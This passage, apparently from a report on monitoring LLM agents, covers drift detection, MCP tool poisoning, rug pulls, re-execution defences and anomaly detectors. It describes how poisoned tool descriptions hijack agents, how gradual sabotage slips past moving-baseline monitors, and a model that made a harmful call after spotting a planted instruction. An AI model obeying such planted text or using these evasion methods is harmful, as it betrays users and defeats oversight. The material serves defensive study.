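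Most of the faults were ones that Dubey had injected, which made the moment of onset known. Detection varied widely by type of fault and by dataset:

| Injected fault | Share of runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Chain of tool errors within a run | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5% to 50% |
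| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detected faults well when they changed the agent's actions but poorly when they changed only the content. On ATBench, an outside collection of runs labelled safe or unsafe, it likewise caught 51% of the runs in which an agent exceeded its privileges but only 4% of those with inaccurate information.

None of the monitors of this type that Dubey tested caught slow goal drift, even though the method is meant to catch small, lasting shifts. A likely explanation is that the CUSUM adds up surprise, and a slowly drifting agent is rarely surprising because each step follows predictably from the one before. A CUSUM avoids this problem if it measures deviation from a fixed value, as the one on the purchasing agent's prices does by comparing every reading with the same €400.

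Accumulating deviations across steps helped most when a run continued for many steps after the fault began. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless one that measures how far each step lies from normal, using 1,002 runs with injected faults. The CUSUM monitor's advantage in detection was 9 percentage points when three or fewer steps remained after the fault began, 14 points for four to eight steps, and 40 points for nine or more.

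Many failures leave less time than that. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research project, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of onset and only 7% lasted nine or more. The monitor ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught only 4.8% of the failures. The purchasing agent's sessions have only six steps, and the payment comes in the fifth. A sum that restarts with every order would have little to add up, so the agent's trend-based controls should run across sessions.

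The injected faults may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. In 30 further runs, Dubey raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes output more random, and let the agents fail on their own. Eleven failed, seven by stopping silently before finishing the task. Monitors with their original calibration separated failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Monitors given a new baseline at the higher temperature still flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but the study gives little reason to expect the figures for injected faults to hold in ordinary use.

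### Monitors fitted to another model

A monitor's baseline for normal behavior does not carry over from one model to another. Dubey fitted the main monitor to agents running Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected faults. It flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.527, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Refitting the monitor on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the problem was the calibration, not the new model's failures.

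*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a similar failure in long conversations. In 100-turn dialogues, a model had to track a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question at every turn. For each model, the difficulty of the questions changed on a schedule in 18 dialogues and did not in 12 others. Şenol developed CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The rules detected the scheduled change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues on Llama-3 and 1 of 18 on Gemma.

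The monitor's design caused part of that failure. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and discarded the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change in some dialogues came at turn 34. In a later check, Şenol removed the delay and compared each reading with the first 30 turns. This version detected 14 of 18 changes on Llama-3 and 15 of 18 on Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama-3 dialogues. It raised none on GPT-4o-mini, the model Şenol had used to set the thresholds. Both versions need the correct answers to measure accuracy, and an operator rarely has those while an agent is working.

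Signals that can be computed without knowing the right answers performed worse. When GPT-4o-mini worked from the full conversation history, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same turns, the textual similarity of repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a control set to act when similarity falls would not have triggered. The share of repeated replies that agreed on the answer fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost. Şenol's explanation is that a model that has adopted a wrong state can still reason from it coherently and repeatably.

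Şenol also calculated the smallest drop in accuracy that can be reliably detected in a single conversation. If accuracy is normally 80% and the control averages it over 20 turns, a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate needs a drop of at least 24 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling six conversations at the same turn reduces this minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. Repeated checks increase the minimum. In simulations with the actual detectors, a drop had to be about 50 points to be detected in a single conversation, while the real drops were between 10 and 30.

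Pooling is easy for the purchasing agent because it handles 200 similar sessions a day. If 95% of its orders normally go to the cheapest suitable supplier, the same formula gives a smallest detectable drop of about 4 percentage points in one day's orders. An agent that spends a month on a single task has no similar sessions to pool, so a trend-based control on its work will be weaker.

### Fixed and moving baselines

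Even when an agent's model stays the same, prices rise, suppliers come and go, and an agent with a memory learns. An operator can compare the agent's current readings with those from one fixed period or with a baseline that moves with recent readings. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) show in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that both choices have a serious weakness.

The simulation had five agents, each using GPT-4o-mini and its own database of answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed over time, with a 4% chance of an update in each round. Every agent started with a different part of the answers and could learn the rest only by questioning the others. Learning was necessary because agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, the level of chance.

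The monitor summarised the whole group's behaviour in each round as one number and raised an alarm when that number was too many standard deviations from its baseline. When the baseline was fixed to rounds 100 to 300, the monitor raised repeated false alarms because the group's behaviour had changed as it learned. Using the previous 200 rounds as a moving baseline largely eliminated these false alarms.

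Helm and colleagues then turned one agent into a saboteur. From round 400, the probability that it answered a question with a planted phrase rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 rounds, the monitor with the moving baseline raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the baseline moved along with the sabotage and the readings stayed largely within bounds. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the sudden attack but settled at a lower level after the gradual one.

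Once a lasting shift has filled the baseline window, here after 200 rounds, the shifted behaviour becomes the baseline, and the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate. An attacker who spreads a change over many windows never creates a large difference within any one of them. Helm and colleagues argue that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, although they did not test one. They also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every attacker.

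The experiments have limits. For the repeated trials and the larger simulations, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple program that looked up stored answers. In one such simulation of 100,000 agents, 100 saboteurs spread the planted phrase to 57% of the others, while the monitor raised alarms less often than in clean runs. The method also used later rounds to calculate each round's number, data a live monitor would not have.

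The same trade-off appears in the purchasing agent's prices. Suppose the average order starts at €400 and rises by 20 cents each working day. A moving baseline of the last 20 days stays about €2.10 behind, so a rule that alarms at three standard deviations, or about €17, would go off only by chance. After a year of 250 working days, the average order would cost €450 and the company would have overspent by €1.25 million. A CUSUM with k = 0.5, h = 5 and a fixed baseline of €400 would alarm on about day 31, when the average reaches €406.20 and the overspend is about €20,000. The CUSUM would raise the same alarm if the agent were buying well and the suppliers had raised their prices.

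### Recalibration and a fixed reference

An operator has to recalibrate a trend-based control whenever the agent's model, tools or settings change. Dubey concludes that the healthy runs used for calibration must come from the exact conditions in which the agent will work, including the temperature setting and typical response times. The calculation took 1.7 seconds for the main monitor, but collecting enough healthy runs takes much longer, and the agent has no reliable trend-based control until they are available. Xie adds that an alarm can also be a reason to recalibrate, because a real change in the system's behaviour may invalidate the earlier guarantees.

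Frequent recalibration can hide gradual drift, however. A company that refits its monitor every month on the latest month's orders has a moving baseline, even if each version stays fixed until the next. If prices rose by 20 cents a day, each refit would raise the baseline by about €4. After five months it would be about €20 higher, possibly without an alarm.

Helm and colleagues suggest running a moving-baseline rule for single readings alongside a CUSUM with a moving baseline, since one might catch a slow change that the other misses. This may help, but both baselines would still adjust to a slow enough change. It is safer to add a reference that changes only when a person approves it. The purchasing company would keep its original €400 on file and compare every new baseline with it. Legitimate changes will also trigger this check, so it should lead to a review rather than an automatic stop.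 If the reviewer finds that suppliers have raised their list prices by 3%, the reference moves to €412, and the log records who approved the change and why.

The agent has to be behaving correctly during the reference period. Helm and colleagues note that an attacker who is already active then can distort the standard used to judge later behaviour. The standard can also be distorted without an attacker. In Şenol's dialogues with full history, accuracy began to fall in the first few turns, before any detector had a reference. The purchasing company should therefore check the orders in its reference period by hand, against invoices and competing offers.

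It should also choose a quantity that keeps its meaning when the agent changes. Dubey's transfer test shows that a record of one model's wording or response times is useless for its successor. The price paid above the cheapest suitable offer means the same thing whichever model places the order, and it doesn't rise merely because all suppliers charge more.

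## How a compromised tool shows

A compromised tool can do harm in a single step, so a trend-based control usually reacts too late. An operator can instead check whether the tool still matches the version the company approved, and whether the agent's calls have changed.

### How agents find and call tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a count of more than 177,000 registered tools. The share that can change something outside the agent, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

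In MCP, a server is a program that offers one or more tools, and a client inside the harness connects to it. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally lists the inputs the tool accepts. The harness passes this information to the model, and the client sends the model's tool calls to the server.

The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The first version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

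The model receives a tool's description as text, alongside the user's request, and cannot reliably tell guidance on using the tool from an instruction to do something else. In *MCPGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace many attacks to this design, because MCP offers no way to verify where a description came from or whether it is safe. A poisoned tool can do harm without running, because the model reads its description while planning and may then misuse a different, legitimate tool. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) cite a success rate of 84.2% for an automated method of writing such descriptions.

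### Four places where the change can sit

| Case | What somebody has altered | Does the definition still match the approved one? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | The description, before the operator approved it | Yes | A review before approval; odd calls afterwards |
| Rug pull | The definition, after approval | No | A comparison with the approved definition |
| Altered return values | The data that the tool sends back | Yes | Repeated test queries; a second source; odd calls |
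| Malicious dependency | A software package that the server relies on | Usually | A check of every package; new network connections from the server |

The security company Invariant Labs gave a much-cited example of a poisoned description, in which a tool that offered a fact of the day could send a user's entire WhatsApp chat history to an attacker. Wang and colleagues call this a real-world example, but Acharya and Gupta describe it as a demonstration, and neither paper names a victim. Wang and colleagues also say somebody had modified the tool to do this, which would make it a rug pull as well.

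A rug pull does not necessarily break the rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose draft specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, warns that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. It also describes attackers who spread the change over many small updates. An operator who compares each update only with the previous one can miss the cumulative change, as a monitor with a moving baseline can, so each update should be compared with the version that a person last reviewed in full.

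Altered return values can contain hidden instructions or false facts. An attacker who doesn't control the server can still plant either one in a web page or email that an uncompromised tool fetches.

A malicious dependency can be the hardest case to detect. Acharya and Gupta point out that the server's own code stays the same while a package it uses copies data elsewhere. The agent's log may then look normal, and the evidence is in the server's network traffic. If the catalogue's owner runs the server, the purchasing company cannot inspect the packages or the traffic.

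### How often poisoned tools succeed

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace tested 18 models in 12 set-ups. Eleven were agent frameworks, ready-made software for building a harness, and one was OpenAI's plain programming interface. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server whose tools carried one of 45 attacks. They planted a secret in the agent's working folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and ran a separate web server that recorded any contact with the attacker's address.

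This gave 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a valid result. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the valid runs, or 22.9%. A run counted as a success if the agent issued a call aimed at the attacker or read a planted file. The secret verifiably reached the attacker in only 255 runs, about 3%. That number probably understates the danger, because about half of the successful attacks directed the agent to the malicious server's own tools, which were built to record the call without sending anything on.

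The choice of model affected attack success most. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of valid runs with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the 12 set-ups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, although individual models' rates typically varied by about 10 percentage points across those nine.

No framework inspected the descriptions, and the two lowest rates were due to other features. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not accept two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate, at 34.4%.

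A model's replies could help reveal a compromised tool. Claude Opus 4.8 issued 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description, and an operator who logs such refusals would know to inspect the tool. The harness should also act on these warnings rather than rely on the model to stop, because in 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a planted instruction and then made the harmful call anyway.

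The low rates may make some models look safer than they are. The attacks used published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and each test was a single request rather than a long exchange.

Shaikh and Montaruli also filed five reports with four organisations responsible for such software, and the organisations rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what a server provides. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. Companies that use these frameworks therefore have to add their own checks.

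### Checks on the tool itself

A poisoned description has to be caught before approval, because every later comparison will use it as the standard. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine merely mentioned another tool by name. The scanner missed attacks that were outside the description, in another language or phrased as company policy. A person should therefore read the description of any tool that can reach money or private data.

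After approval, an operator has several ways to check that a tool is still the same:

- **A pinned version** restricts the harness to one release of the server's software.
- **A hash** is a short fingerprint computed from the approved definition. Any change to the text, even a corrected comma, produces a different value.
- **A signature** shows which publisher issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since. It stays valid if the publisher turns malicious or loses control of its signing key.
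- **A publisher check** confirms that the server answering a call is the one the company approved. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, point out that MCP does not make this check mandatory, so an agent connected to several servers can run a tool from the wrong provider.

The harness has to make the comparison itself, because MCP relies on the server to send a notification when its tool list changes, and a malicious server can leave it out. The public MCP registry, a directory of servers, can't replace this comparison. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), it keeps versions of a server's description, package and network address, but not of its tool definitions. The frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request the tool list at most once per session, so the start of a session is the natural time to check the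 hash. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this check but did not test it.

Its main weakness is likely to be false alarms. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tracked MCP servers through successive releases, found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been withdrawn. A company whose agents used 100 such tools would have had about 32 changed definitions to review, most of them probably ordinary updates.

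Servers' general descriptions change less often. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study of 19,099 servers in which only 8.6% changed their descriptions over 88.6 days. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all recorded changes, but that study, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), found that rechecking only those servers misses too many changed descriptions. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and checking all servers at regular intervals.

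A hash mismatch is strong evidence that a tool's definition has changed, but weak evidence of an attack. A sensible response is to withhold the new definition from the agent until someone has reviewed it, while the agent's other tools keep working. If the review makes the purchasing agent's catalogue unavailable for an hour, 20 orders have to wait.

### Signals in the agent's calls

If a tool is harmful even though its definition matches, the agent's behaviour may reveal it. The simplest signal is a new destination for data or money, such as an email address or bank account that the company has never used. A hard limit can use an allowlist to block any destination that hasn't been approved.

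Another signal is a tool call that the task does not need. The purchasing agent has no reason to open a personnel file when a manager asks for gloves. Such calls are easy to spot when an agent's sessions follow a fixed pattern, but much harder to spot for a programming agent that may need any file in a project.

Tool-call arguments that contain data from an unrelated tool are a third warning sign. A monitor can search each call for long passages copied from earlier results, although it will miss data that the agent has reworded or encoded. It also needs rules for which transfers are normal. For example, the rules might let an agent copy a product name from the catalogue into an email but flag a catalogue search that contains an email's text.

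Output of the wrong shape, such as a paragraph of text where a price should be, can point to a fault in the tool's answer. The June 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), lets a tool declare the structure of its output but doesn't require it. The harness should check results against the approved copy of that declaration, because a rug pull could change the declaration too. Statistical detectors can combine all four signals, but they need records of normal calls.

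### A catalogue that changes overnight

Suppose somebody breaks into the catalogue's server at 2 a.m. and adds a sentence to the description of its search tool, telling the model to include recent supplier emails in its searches. When the first order of the day begins, the harness fetches the tool list, computes the hash and finds a mismatch. It withholds the definition from the model, so the detection delay is zero steps and no data leaves the company. A reviewer can then compare the old and new texts and find the added sentence.

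A behavioural check can't detect anything at that point. Without the hash check, the agent takes its first four steps as usual, up to reading the supplier's reply. It then searches the catalogue again, with that reply in the search field. The search is unnecessary, and its argument contains text from the email tool. A harness that checks calls before running them can still block this one, but if a monitor reads the log once an hour, up to 20 emails may already have gone out.

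The odd call might also come much later. If the agent followed the planted instruction in one session out of four, the first odd call would come, on average, in the fourth session, after about ten minutes. If it followed the instruction in 1.5% of sessions, the average wait would be about 67 sessions, or more than three hours. A resistant model makes the attack less harmful, but it also gives a behavioural check less to detect, so the poisoned tool stays in place longer.

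Now suppose the intruder changes only the catalogue's data, replacing the main supplier's bank account with a stranger's. The hash still matches because the tool's name, description and schema are the same. Hashing the catalogue's answers wouldn't help, because they are supposed to vary with the query and current prices. The new account number has the right format and the order does need a payment, so the new destination is the only one of the four signals left. The harness can catch it in the fifth step, before the money leaves, if it compares the account with the one in the company's own records.

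*ProbeID* (2026) tests another way to detect changed answers. The method records a tool's replies to fixed queries when the tool is approved, then repeats the queries later and compares the replies. In one case, a live tool's answers changed although its pinned version did not, while two other tools on the same server answered as before. In a simulated rug pull over 16 tasks, the method reduced the share of calls that returned corrupted values from 6.3% to 1.7%.

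The method needs several good test queries. It refused only three of seven changes on the registry side, and three of the four it accepted had just one recorded query. It can also react to harmless events, as when one tool's answer changed because the researchers had altered their own computer. The purchasing company could test with bank details, which rarely change, but an attacker who recognised a test query could answer it correctly.

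### Running a step again

Behavioural checks often cannot determine whether an unusual call belongs to the task. Re-execution tests run the same step again with part of the input changed, then compare the agent's next actions. The reasoning, given in *AttriGuard* (2026), is that the user's request normally causes the next call and tool outputs mainly supply facts for it, whereas in a successful attack the tool output itself causes the call.

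Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request and keep the suspect content. If an attack has taken over the agent, the request should hardly matter:

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool outputs) ≈ P(next action | tool outputs)

At every step, MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's task with a neutral prompt, such as a request to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. If both runs produce similar tool calls, MELON raises an alarm and stops the agent before the call runs. For example, if the purchasing agent tries to email a price list to a stranger in both runs, the manager's request for gloves cannot be the reason. MELON also keeps the second run's earlier calls for comparison, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before it turns to the attacker's.

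Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The figures for GPT-4o were:

| Measure | No defence | MELON | MELON, with the user's request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of four types | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks, strongest type | 51.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Tasks completed when nobody attacks | 80.4% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
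| Tasks completed under attack | 69.1% | 58.8% | 68.7% |

The false-alarm rate was 9.3% (9 of 97 harmless tasks). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks. But some agents handle such requests routinely, so a company whose agent acts on emailed requests could expect many such alarms.

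Of 66 attacks that escaped detection across three models, 73% achieved their aim through the agent's reply to the user, for instance by recommending an expensive purchase, so there was no harmful tool call to compare. MELON would probably miss the altered bank account as well. False data contains no instruction, so nothing would prompt a payment in the second run, and the two runs would not match. The tests used older models and placed every attack in tool outputs, so they do not show how well the method works on poisoned descriptions.

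MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can happen in parallel. The paper also proves that errors fall exponentially as the number of neutral prompts grows. The proof relies on the runs making independent errors, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same outputs each time. Its worked example needs 100 extra runs.

*CausalArmor* (2026) runs fewer tests by checking only privileged actions, such as payments. It leaves out one piece of the context at a time and has a smaller model estimate how much less likely the proposed action becomes. For the purchasing agent, that could limit testing to one step in six, or three in six if emails also count as privileged. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step in four versions, with the user's task present or masked and the tool output original or cleaned. If an action still occurs when the task is masked but not when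 the output is cleaned, the output is probably the cause.

Poisoned output saved in an agent's memory raises the same problem, because it can outlast the tool it came from. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the compute-heavy replays in advance. They return to the moment before an action, rewrite one memory to remove any suspected instruction, and let the agent finish the task with the original memory and again with the rewritten one. They record whether the next action changed, whether an attack or rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. They run each comparison three times and use the majority result. A model with about 7 billion parameters learns to predict these results from what is known before the action, so the live system needs no replays. When this model flags a memory, another model rewrites it.

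Across three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, DriftGuard cut the attack success rate from 20–77% to 3–6%. In the worst case, where the memories stayed dormant until a trigger appeared, task completion rose from 11.5% to 56.1%. DriftGuard added an average of 1.5 seconds per task, while direct replay was about 20 times slower.

Identifying which memory caused the drift was harder. On MPBench, a benchmark where about 4% of the retrieved memories caused drift in agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard found 55% of those memories at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At those rates, only about one flagged memory in five would be harmful. That precision is acceptable for rewriting a memory but too low for stopping the agent. Pan and colleagues also altered only one memory at a time, so their training data does not cover attacks that depend on several memories.

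## Anomaly-based controls

Anomaly-based controls check each step or session separately, so they suit sudden faults such as a hijack, which a trend-based control may not detect until several sessions later. The main difficulty is false alarms. Hijacked sessions are probably rare in ordinary work, so even when a detector does well in tests, most of the sessions it flags can still be healthy.

### How a detector learns what is normal

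The designer first chooses features, the quantities the detector will measure. For the purchasing agent, these could be the tools it calls in a session, their order, the arguments it passes, the amount of data it sends out and the time each call takes. The detector learns the usual values from past sessions, scores how far a new session is from them, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

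Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector that learns only from successful runs, so a company can set one up before it is first attacked. The purchasing company could train it on orders where the goods arrived and the invoice matched.

At each step, the detector reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally before it chooses an action. It measures how many standard deviations each activation lies from its average in the successful runs and combines these deviations into a single distance. A run's score is the distance at its most unusual step, because averaging over many ordinary steps could hide a strange one. The alarm threshold is the score that 10% of successful runs exceed. For the purchasing agent, that would mean about 20 false alarms a day.

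The detector's AUROC (a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance) was 0.787 on 660 customer-service runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Counting steps alone gave 0.716. For failures with no visible symptom such as a tool error, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.624.

A language model that judged the same runs called 99% of them failures, and its confidence scores distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and both successful and failed conversations could end with the same polite hand-off to a human. A company that rents its model usually can't access the model's activations, so it has to use features from the agent's log.

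### The Mahalanobis distance

Checking features one at a time misses odd combinations. Suppose the purchasing agent's orders average 10 product lines, with a standard deviation of 4, and the text it sends out in a session averages 20 kilobytes, also with a standard deviation of 4. Longer orders need longer emails, so the two features have a correlation of 0.8. The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes that correlation into account. For two features with standardised values z₁ and z₂ and correlation r:

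D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

| Session | Product lines | Text sent out | z₁, z₂ | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 16 | 26 kB | +1.5, +1.5 | 2.5 |
| Small order | 4 | 26 kB | −1.5, +1.5 | 22.5 |

Both sessions lie 1.5 standard deviations from the average on each feature, but the small order with a lot of outgoing text breaks the usual pattern, as it might if the agent were leaking data. If the features follow bell curves, D² exceeds 9.21 in 1% of healthy sessions. A threshold at that level would pass the large order and flag the small one, since only about one in 77,000 healthy sessions would match or exceed the small order's score of 22.5.

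For any number of features, the formula is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measured values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in machine learning, notes that the method is sensitive to errors in the covariance matrix and assumes that normal data form roughly an ellipse. If the purchasing agent handled both small stationery orders and large orders for machine parts, the average would fall between the two groups. A session at that average would score as perfectly normal, even though no healthy session looks like it.

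Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to five scores for an agent system, including efficiency, safety and cost. In simulated goal drift, the false-alarm rate was 4.5% with fixed limits on each metric, 3.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, and 0.9% when the distance was combined with moving-average thresholds. The combination detected drift in an average of 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits. These figures are averages of only ten simulated runs, and the paper's figures for detection speed are inconsistent. The reported improvement over fixed limits is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across all fault types, but the results show differences of 6.7 seconds for drift and 7.5 seconds for safety violations.

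### Which features carry the signal

The choice of features can matter more than the choice of method. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared two sets of features on RAS-Eval, a collection of agent sessions with and without attacks. The first set was metadata: the tool's name, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the answer. The second was the content of the arguments and answers, converted into embeddings by a language model. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. XGBoost, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 with content. It caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of sessions without attacks.

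These results come from tests on tasks that were absent from the training data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, a metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898. The detector had learned which tools belonged to which task, which does not help it on new tasks.

Small changes to a tool call remained hard to detect. The neural network caught 87% of the attacks that altered both a tool's arguments and its answer, but only 37% of the 57 that altered the arguments alone. Replacing one account number in a payment, for example, alters only the arguments.

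Even the content results may be too favourable. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the healthy ones came from eight, so the detectors may partly have recognised that model's writing style. On ATBench, a collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784.

### Sequence models, templates and trained verifiers

The order of steps can be abnormal even when each step is ordinary. A sequence model learns which steps usually follow which. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained such a model on 5,752 normal sessions. The model compresses a session into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. It reconstructs familiar sequences well but strange ones badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly. A second part of the model checks whether the steps fit the user's task.

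Trajectory Guard achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of anomalies caught) of 0.88 to 0.94 on tests with about as many anomalous sessions as healthy ones. Detectors that averaged a session's steps, ignoring their order, scored at most 0.69. GPT-5 created the anomalies by inserting steps into healthy sessions, so they may be easier to spot than real faults. Trajectory Guard also caught 86% and 92% of the faults in two outside datasets, but neither contained healthy sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. It takes 32 milliseconds per session on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for a language-model judge. Its accuracy falls for sessions of more than ten steps because it compresses each session into 128 numbers, which cannot hold enough detail.

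Rule-based templates define normal behaviour explicitly. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers from healthy records which tools come before which others. It splits each record into short standard sequences, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each occurs. A new session must match a known sequence and meet its conditions. A template for the purchasing agent might require it to open the product's record before it pays, and to order gloves only from suppliers of protective clothing.

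On one test agent, which handled purchase requests for a car manufacturer, TraceAegis detected 93% of the abnormal sessions using DeepSeek-V3 as its language model. The same model detected 76% when it judged the sessions without templates. In an exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 sessions in which testers had tampered with the sequence of steps. In one of these sessions, the agent wrote its final report before the check that the report depended on.

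Templates can also preserve mistakes. TraceAegis adds relations between tools as it processes more records but never removes any, so if the healthy records accidentally include an attack, TraceAegis could permanently treat it as acceptable.

A trained verifier is a language model that has learned from labelled examples to judge an agent's work. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 sessions, half of which contained errors the researchers had introduced. These errors included wrong tool calls, pointless loops and continuing to work after the task was finished. The verifier reached an average F1 score of 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without this training.

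TrajAD also identifies the step where the error began, so the harness can return the agent to the previous step to retry. It identified both the step and the error correctly in 54% of cases, while the untrained models stayed below 10%. Returning to an earlier step is useful for a draft email but does not reverse a payment, and if TrajAD identifies the wrong step, the original error remains.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

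Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on three quantities:

precision = (attack share × detection rate) / (attack share × detection rate + healthy share × false-alarm rate)

Suppose attackers hijack 2% of sessions, and a detector catches 80% of the hijacked sessions but also flags 20% of the healthy ones. Out of 1,000 sessions, it catches 16 of the 20 hijacked ones and flags 196 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 16 of its 212 alarms are true, a precision of 7.5%.

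For half the alarms to be true, the false alarms must not outnumber the 16 true ones. That requires a false-alarm rate of 16/980, or about 1.6%. The rarer the attacks, the lower it has to be:

| Share of sessions hijacked | Precision with 20% false alarms | False-alarm rate at which half the alarms are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% | 8.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 0.2% |

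The last row matches the earlier example of 10 bad orders in 4,000. Showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 healthy sessions without an alarm, because zero alarms in n healthy sessions means the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The purchasing agent needs seven or eight days to produce that many sessions.

The published results look different at a 2% attack rate. The false-alarm rates for Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis in this table follow from their published precision and detection rates:

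| System | Anomalies caught | Healthy sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | 93% | 7% | 21% |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | about 5% | about 26% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 93% | about 7% | about 21% |
| TraceAegis with Gemini 2.0 Flash, purchasing | 86% | about 1% | about 65% |

The Gemini result is the most promising, but it implies only about three false alarms in 300 healthy sessions, so one or two more would lower the precision considerably. TrajAD would do worse than the systems in the table. If its error rate is the same on healthy and faulty sessions, it flags about 17% of the healthy ones, and its precision would be about 9%.

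Some researchers now report precision at a stated attack rate instead of at the share of attacks in the test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical actions, uses this method.

### An audit of eleven evaluations

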